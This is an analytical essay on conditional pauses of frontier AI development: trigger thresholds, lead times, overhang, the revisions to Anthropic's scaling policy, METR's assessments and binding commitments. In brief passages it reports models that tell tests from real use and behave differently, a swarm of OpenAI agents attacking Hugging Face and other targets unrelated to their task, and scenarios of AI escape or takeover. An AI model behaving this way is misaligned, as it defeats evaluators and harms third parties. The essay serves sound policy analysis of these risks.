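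The first reader then suggested a third way a conditional pause could fail. Even if one model's test result halted all large training runs, people elsewhere might reach the same ability by finding better algorithms or modifying models already released. A larger safety margin would help, but the reader wondered whether tests with a proper margin should have triggered a pause already. The defender preferred to keep testing the strongest models during the pause, tighten the limits as algorithms improved, and withdraw any model that people had made too capable. That would rule out publishing model weights, since nobody can withdraw them afterward. The defender added that better algorithms would undermine an unconditional pause too, and the reader answered that an unconditional pause at least starts with a bigger margin.

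The defender's confidence in the tests looks less justified today. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes models that can tell testing from real use and behave differently in each. This makes a late trigger harder to trust, although behaving better in a test is not the same as hiding an ability. The defender's answer about algorithms is stronger, because a pause that can tighten after it starts needs a smaller margin beforehand.

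### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, calls the general problem the evidence dilemma, in which AI systems become more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. *The AI evidence dilemma*, a One Giant Leap newsletter article about the 2026 edition, explains that policymakers can't always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little is also risky.

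The severity of the dilemma depends on how fast AI progresses, which the experts leave open. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, they think progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. A conditional pause eases the dilemma because people debate the evidence before it arrives and can then decide faster, though the evidence doesn't arrive any sooner.

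Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to making regulation wait for strong evidence. One call for evidence-based policy they cite is "Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst", from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casper and his colleagues agree that policymakers need evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads them to systematically neglect some kinds of risk. They also point out that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation before, as with tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They conclude that governments should first adopt rules that help people find and study AI's risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

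Their criticism applies to any conditional pause whose trigger requires something close to proof, especially since AI companies hold much of the evidence. But a trigger that both sides agree on in advance also guards against the tobacco industry's tactic, because nobody can raise the standard after seeing the result. Their remedy, better disclosure, should also appeal to people who favor speed. If AI ability doubles every four months and disclosure cuts the lead time from a year to six months, negotiators can set the trigger almost three times as high.

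### Slowing down before the sign appears

In an essay on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Westover asks readers to imagine a magic box that can tell whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. Westover argues that pausing only when the box detects such a danger would still be a mistake. AI companies have poor security, so someone could steal a model that was too dangerous to release, or the methods for building it. A pause with no set date might surprise governments and leave them too little time to coordinate with other countries. Developers would also have a reason to avoid releasing models or running tests in which the models might misbehave, which would give the public a false sense of security.

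No such box exists, and nobody knows even in theory how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Westover therefore expects auditors to make loose judgments under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and to favor some companies over others. This is less of a problem when the trigger is just a test score, but a conditional pause still requires the same kind of judgment when a developer asks to resume. The arguments about theft, surprise and avoided tests apply fully to a conditional pause.

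In November 2026, two members of the group proposed an alternative that doesn't depend on a danger sign. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing work, sort it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish each category's share after an independent auditor has checked the figures. It then proposes a cap on the share that goes to capabilities research, which includes training stronger models, testing new algorithms and producing training data.

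In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research, 19% in serving customers and 4% in other research, such as safety. After a shift that reduces capabilities research to about a fifth, serving customers takes 51% and other research 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as an international agreement. If a pause takes a year to set up, the cap would provide about enough time to do so.

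The cap would take time to put in place too. Larsen and Dean published their proposal on November 18, six weeks before the cap would begin, and a later start would presumably mean a shorter delay. They also admit that capabilities research is hard to distinguish from other work.

How much delay a pause produces depends heavily on what developers have to stop. Lifland estimates that keeping new models out of AI research for their first 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Postponing one large training run for six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A conditional pause that stopped only large training runs could therefore start on time and still achieve very little.

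Starting with one country could shorten the lead time, since domestic rules don't have to wait for a treaty. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest it may be good to begin with American rules and extend them abroad later. They expect a US slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

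The cap begins on a fixed date whatever the tests show, so people who favor speed would have to make much the same concession as under an unconditional pause, though a milder one. In return, customers in Larsen and Dean's example get more than two and a half times as much computing power, so anyone who mainly wants existing AI to do more useful work may lose little.

### Reasons to pause later

Waiting gives researchers stronger models to study, which was one of the reasons behind the 2023 proposal. Bostrom develops the point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope their methods carry over. Once developers have built AGI, but before they release it widely, researchers can probe it directly while slowly raising its abilities. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year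 of fairly fast progress with help from advanced AI. Progress would then return to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, even speeding up beforehand is worthwhile, to reach the productive period sooner. A longtermist would probably want the final pause to last longer.

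Suppose the risk is 20%. A year's pause now would cut it by a tenth, to 18%, while a year's pause with the finished system would halve it, to 10%. If missing the later pause leaves the risk at 20%, aiming for it is the better plan as long as it has more than a 20% chance of starting in time. But missing it could mean a much stronger system arrives when nobody is ready. If that would raise the risk to 40%, the later pause needs more than about a 73% chance of starting in time to be the better plan. Sudden progress makes people more likely to miss the later pause, and probably makes missing it more dangerous.

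Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know how risky the finished system is and tests it repeatedly while making it safer. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk. The developer initially considers seven risk levels equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. If the first test came before any safety work, a failure would raise the average to about 80% and a pass would lower it to about 20%. The tests are poor at distinguishing similar risks, since a system with a 10% risk is only slightly more likely to pass than one with a 20% risk.

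In Bostrom's model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing safety tests and to wait if it keeps failing, which no fixed delay allows. This is a strong argument for basing the decision on evidence, provided, as Bostrom adds, that the people in charge will act on it. But his plan also assumes that developers can safely keep a finished system in the laboratory while they study it. If the system could escape, or a foreign government could steal it, the danger would already have begun by the time developers paused.

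### Does an early pause store up a jump?

A pause that comes too early can also do harm. Bostrom fears that people would see it as pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would help. Ignored warnings might have a similar effect if no catastrophe followed, because they would discredit the people who gave them.

He also raises the problem of overhang, the leap in AI capabilities that may come when a pause ends, which he says could result from better algorithms as well as better hardware. In an extreme case, the pause might last until someone could run dangerous AI on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

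The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. Suppose the computing power a company can buy for a given sum doubles every two years, and better algorithms each year double what it can do with that power. A two-year pause that stopped only large training runs would lead to an eightfold jump when it ended. If the pause also stopped work on algorithms, the jump would be only twofold.

Overhang is a better argument for a short pause than for a late one, because the gain depends on how long the pause lasts, not on when it begins. If ability rises in proportion, an eightfold jump would take a system from one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level to one-eighth, which is still safe, but from half the dangerous level to four times that level. A late pause is therefore more dangerous in this respect, unless it is much shorter or the developer has made the system safe by the time it ends.

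Suddenly lifting a cap on capabilities research would also cause a jump. If regulators lifted a 15% cap overnight, the company in Larsen and Dean's example could go back to 64% and more than quadruple its research, even before using any chips it had bought in the meantime. Raising the cap in steps would avoid much of this jump. Leicht thinks that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, but he is more open to adjusting its speed, which he compares to flattening a curve.

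In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argues that rapid advances in AI models create some overhangs, and that a slower pace would give the leading laboratories time to reduce them. He thinks the laboratories' support for pacing may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to them.

### A case for pacing that favors speed

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defends a slower pace on behalf of people who want AI to advance quickly. The essay's motto, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that people who move carefully finish sooner because they make fewer mistakes.

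The idea can work even for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. Suppose that unrestrained development has a 30% chance of causing an accident so bad that governments shut it down for five years, which is an expected delay of 18 months. A six-month slowdown that halves the chance of the accident would cut the expected delay by nine months, so powerful AI would arrive three months sooner on average. A slowdown of that length brings powerful AI sooner on average if it reduces the chance of a shutdown by more than ten percentage points.

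wolajacy, who expects a pause to bring on an AI winter, would reject the calculation because it assumes that the slowdown ends on time. That fear is a reason to prefer a cap that lets companies keep earning money from customers to a complete halt.

Others who favor speed worry mainly about China. Westover puts the American lead at several months, which would make a year's pause look reckless. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may slow overall US progress little, if at all, because the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI improves, a country can increasingly turn computing power into research by running more AI researchers and experiments at once. Parrack considers how the advantage might fail, for instance if China pooled its computing power and the US couldn't, or if export controls broke down. If the advantage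 holds, the US can allow for a longer lead time and a longer pause than its present lead in models suggests.

### How sudden will progress be?

Whether a late trigger can work depends mainly on how quickly dangerous abilities double compared with how long a pause takes to put in place. If abilities double every eight months and a pause takes six months, the trigger can be set as high as 59% of the dangerous level. Researchers would then have strong models to study before the pause, and those who favor waiting for evidence would be right. But those who want to slow down now would be right if abilities double every two months and a pause takes a year, because the only safe trigger would come so early that it would hardly differ from an unconditional pause.

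Cotra (2026) finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, a pause that takes a year to set up would begin too late even if the danger sign appeared today. METR recently estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did before late 2025. If dangerous abilities had been doubling every four months and sped up by the same factor, a trigger meant to give a year's warning would have to be set at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level instead of one-eighth.

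Others expect less abrupt change. Naam (2026) argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI is not about to start improving itself explosively. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, tests of engineering skill will exaggerate how quickly other dangers are approaching.

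The two sides may mean different things by "fast". Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many opponents of pacing imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards but still not all that fast. Someone who imagines that pace can reasonably expect to have time to react. Asking both sides what doubling times they expect would probably reveal more than asking whether they support a pause.

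A trigger can also come too late without an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should center on one. Steady improvement can also have sudden effects. A model that gets each step of a ten-step cyberattack right 80% of the time will complete the whole attack only about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. A trigger based on completed attacks would therefore give much less warning than one based on how often the model gets each step right.

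Since nobody knows the doubling time, negotiators would do better to focus on shortening the lead time. If they can cut it to three months, the trigger can be set as high as 35% of the dangerous level even if abilities double every two months, and 77% if they double every eight. Shortening the lead time means preparing the pause before the sign appears, with audited records of computing use and a law that already allows an agency to order a halt. Larsen and Dean argue that regulators could write more workable rules faster if companies had already built and tested such records.

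Negotiators could also set two triggers. At one-eighth of the dangerous level, companies would have to open their records and accept a cap on capabilities research, and at about a third they would have to stop. Those who favor speed would lose much less from the first step than from a halt, and the second would come late enough for researchers to have strong models to study. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within months would still have good reason to reject this plan, because there might not be time to put even the first step in place.

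## Do developers and governments stop when the sign appears?

Even if the danger sign appears in time, a promise to stop is hardest to keep when it falls due, which economists call a commitment problem. When a company signs a conditional pause, stopping is a remote possibility, while public trust and lighter regulation may come at once. By the time the danger sign appears, the company has already had those benefits and would bear the full losses from stopping. It also has a more powerful model, probably more money, and better knowledge than its critics of what the test results mean.

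In an earlier example, a company gave the danger sign a 5% chance of appearing and valued a pause after it at −2. Signing the deal lowered the company's expected value by only 0.1, but once the sign appears, keeping the promise lowers it by the full 2. Unless breaking the promise would be even worse for the company, it has a reason to decide that the test was flawed or that circumstances have changed, and its managers may sincerely believe this.

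Campaigners face a similar temptation when a developer meets the release condition. They then have to accept that work will resume, which gives them a motive to say that the safeguards aren't good enough.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because the company has published every version since 2023. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI safety levels, modeled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Each level required certain security for the model's weights and safeguards on its use.

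Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

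Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", so in its 2023 policy it measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. It added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. But it reserved the right to change the safety levels through a formal process, and it had not yet defined level 4.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping | How rivals' conduct mattered |
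|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause training or delay release if safeguards fell behind | A rival's dangerous model was no excuse |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Not to train or release models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | To carry out its own safety plans, with no general promise to pause | Anthropic would follow stricter standards if confident that relevant rivals did too |

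The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards. The company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. In the current version (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide standards.

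### Why the promise changed

Anthropic's explanation is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others kept building with weak safeguards, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

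The argument is serious. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, too, a single firm may gain little by leaving a race that the others continue. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it ruled out using their behavior as an excuse. And it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

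A board member wrote that the new policy allows more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He gives up flexibility because he knows he will be tempted to misuse it, which is also the reason for making a conditional pause hard to revise.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a living document. It did change the policy openly, more than eight months before announcing that it had met one of its most important thresholds. That is better than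 discovering a loophole afterward. Still, if the company can withdraw a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, people who favor caution shouldn't give up much in exchange for it.

### Other companies and the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a conditional pause, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them.

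OpenAI originally had a clear stopping rule. In the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it would not further develop a model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, it added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

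OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's change because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. But if several companies adopt similar clauses, one careless release could loosen the rules for all of them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So even if companies later weaken their promises, those promises can influence laws that the companies can't change on their own.

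### Promises made in hindsight

In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, Michael Dickens suggests that developers should act as if they had made if-then commitments some years ago. They would ask which abilities people would have named then as reasons to stop. If AI now has those abilities, they would pause until suitable safeguards were in place. The proposal is meant to counter the tendency to raise the threshold for pausing each time a model reaches it.

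One reply is that the early triggers were badly chosen. Someone writing in 2015 might have chosen the ability to pass for a human in conversation as a trigger, but that ability turned out not to be catastrophic. Amodei makes a related point about the 2023 calls for a pause. He argues that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

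But if nothing terrible happens after a model reaches a trigger, that doesn't show the trigger was bad. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should stop when the good test described earlier gives an alarm, even though about three-quarters of such alarms are false and the trigger will therefore usually seem mistaken afterward.

Knowing whether anyone objected to a trigger before a model came close to reaching it helps distinguish a bad trigger from an inconvenient one. Negotiators could allow changes to a trigger only while the best models score below half of its threshold, and require both sides' consent after that. Some poor triggers would stay in force, so the speed-favoring side would have to accept a few unnecessary pauses. Retroactive commitments lack this protection because people would be choosing the old triggers today, knowing which ones AI has already reached.

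### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

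| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI has sped up its progress by less than a factor of two |
| October 26 | In its filing to sell shares to the public, it warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic's progress |
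| November 10 | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |
| November 19 | Its shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Amodei announces a delay in training the next model |

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

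METR also reviewed the August report, and its findings show how hard it can be to tell when a company has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

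The public and private versions also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) found that the public version said AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two, while the private one added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The best estimate is 1.97 and the true figure could be well above or below it, so whether the trigger of 2 has been reached depends on how someone chooses to round the estimate.

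Cotra judged on November 6, four days before Anthropic's announcement, that the company had already crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much AI would have to add to researchers' labor to double the pace of overall progress. Progress depends on hardware as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labor. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers would need four to nine times as much effective labor, the square of the speedup. Since easy discoveries run out sooner at this pace, she raised her estimate to about ten times.

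If she is right, a company that stopped using AI for research now would lose about nine-tenths of its effective research labor, whereas a few years earlier it would have lost almost none.

### What followed the announcement

Anthropic did not stop development when it declared the threshold met, and its policy didn't require it to. The policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, systematic tests of the company's models' behavior, and public reports open to outside review. Earlier versions would have required the company to assess whether its safeguards were adequate for a model at this threshold and to hold the model back if they weren't.

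Nine days before its shares began trading, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based that decision on its own forecasts rather than waiting for proof. But disclosure was much easier because the company didn't have to stop. The announcement was also in a securities filing, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

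Anthropic had strong reasons to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research, and puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A promise to stop AI-driven research would have contradicted what the company was telling investors about its future.

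Anthropic also rewrote the threshold shortly before reaching it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. An update can make a threshold stricter or clearer, and counting expected as well as observed progress makes it easier to reach. Even so, people who favor caution would be right to want a say in such changes.

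### Amodei's waiting period and the six-week delay

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

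He responded to these danger signs with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic itself will try a 14-day version of this wait for each model that "advances the frontier". The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least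 six weeks, from November to January.

Lifland estimates how much time these measures would gain. In his table, a "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that can fully automate AI research.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

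The six-week training delay, during which research continues, gains only the two or three days mentioned earlier, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The figures for the 60-to-90-day period assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so a company that advanced in many small steps might lose less time.

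The delay has some features of a conditional pause. Amodei says the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That is very close to the situation in which Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause. But he says no incident prompted the delay, so outsiders had no trigger to check. Anthropic also decides for itself when the delay ends, since it may last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

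News reports also disagreed about what had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release, while the quoted passage concerns training. The difference matters because a company that only delays release can still speed up progress by using its newest model for research.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a model and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. A third didn't expect Amodei to betray the public's trust for a small gain, but thought he might if superintelligence were only months away. If the third commenter is right, the promise becomes less reliable as the stakes rise.

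The company is giving up more than the training schedule shows. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. But its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would do much commercial harm. A stop of a year or more would be a much better test of whether the company is willing to give up its lead.

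### "We would stop"

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. This is a conditional pause triggered by a change in the company's beliefs. He doesn't say what evidence would change those beliefs, how sure the company would have to be, or who would decide. Outsiders can't check whether the condition has been met, and whoever decides would have a strong financial reason to remain optimistic.

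EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework in January 2027 on the pace of AI development. Anthropic could use the framework to name the evidence that would make it stop. People who favor speed should welcome this too, since a stated trigger would prevent the company from stopping because of a change of mood.

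### Stopping only if rivals stop

Under its current policy, Anthropic aims to meet its industry-wide standards when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting them. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives an argument for this approach. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then leave the work to the rival and make a bad outcome more likely.

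By this reasoning, there is no level of risk at which the company must stop alone. If its own chance of success fell to 50% and the rival's to 30%, it would still keep building. The argument also depends on the company's belief that it is safer than its rival. Two companies can both believe this about themselves, though at most one of them can be right. An outsider who thinks AI would go equally well in either company's hands would see no harm to safety if one of them stopped.

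A company's promise to stop if its rival does can still help. Suppose each company thinks the chance of success is 80% if it wins the race, 60% if its rival wins, and 90% if both pause. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the overall chance of success is 70%. The table shows how one company would see its options.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 90% | 60% |
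| **Company continues** | 80% | 70% |

The company should stop if it expects its rival to stop, and continue if it expects its rival to continue. If *q* is the probability that the rival stops, the chance of success is 60 + 30*q* percent if the company stops and 70 + 10*q* percent if it continues, so stopping is better when *q* is above 0.5. If a joint pause would raise the chance of success to only 82% instead of 90%, the company would need to be more than 83% sure that its rival would stop.

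When both companies care mainly about safety, each would stop if it could see the other stopping. They need assurance more than penalties, and inspections could provide it. But suppose each company values the profit from being the only one to continue as much as an extra 15 percentage points of safety. Continuing while the rival stops is then worth 95, more than the 90 from a joint pause, so each would break the agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it. The agreement would then need penalties as well as inspections.

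Lifland would also make American policy depend on a rival's behavior, but he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Pausing first gives China time to respond but gives up some of the American lead. Under Anthropic's approach, development continues until rivals agree to strict standards, so there is no pause if negotiations fail.

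### What would make a promise bind

Penalties work best if the parties agree on them before the sign appears. The company in the earlier example will keep its promise if it expects to lose more than 2 by breaking it. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will catch and punish it, the penalty has to be above 4. A company that intends to keep its word expects to lose 0.1 by signing whether or not there is a penalty, because its only loss would come from pausing if the sign appears. A company that refuses to agree to the penalty may be planning to break its promise, or may fear being penalized after a false accusation.

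A fixed penalty can become too small as AI grows more valuable. A penalty just above 4 with a 50% chance of enforcement is enough when stopping costs the company 2, but not if that cost doubles to 4 before the danger sign appears. The parties could tie the penalty to the company's revenue, or have the company deposit money with a third party in advance. A deposit is useful if the company might go bankrupt or become powerful enough to resist a court.

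California's SB 53 only weakly binds developers to their safety promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock offering, about 81,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a company can withdraw a promise without being punished.

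Amodei's proposed law would block companies from training or deploying models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A company could not cancel this conditional pause by revising its own policy. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over the judgments involved, since nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well.

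Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. That seems right for catastrophic risks, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

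Outside evaluators can make it harder to reinterpret a trigger, depending on what they are allowed to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August risk report, relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. In the November assessment, METR had much better access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

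That is an improvement, and readers learned METR's conclusion even though they couldn't see most of the evidence. But an evaluator who works at a company's invitation can lose that access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. For a pause, evaluators would need similar legal backing, including the authority to declare that a trigger has been met and to show a regulator the unredacted evidence. The regulator could then act without revealing research secrets to competitors.

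### What the two governments have agreed to

Governments can impose a pause on every company within their borders, which largely solves the problem of companies promising to pause alone. But governments also have trouble committing to a pause. A test result showing that AI could help cripple another country's computer networks is a danger sign, but it also gives a government a reason to want the system before its rivals have one.

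Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Lotz says US states have led on regulation so far, while politicians in Washington argue over whether federal law should override state law. She adds that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Embedded evaluators would help detect a danger sign, but the government would still need the power to order a stop.

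China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. It is guidance for developers and officials, and sets no threshold at which development must halt. The Chinese company Zhipu accepted the principle of a conditional pause, but the promise it signed in Seoul is voluntary.

In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, along with steps to encourage further cooperation. If both governments used it candidly, they could more easily agree that a danger sign had appeared. But each would still decide for itself whether to stop, and neither could check that the other had stopped. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If both are right, an American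 pause can't last long enough to make the risk very small without China's agreement.
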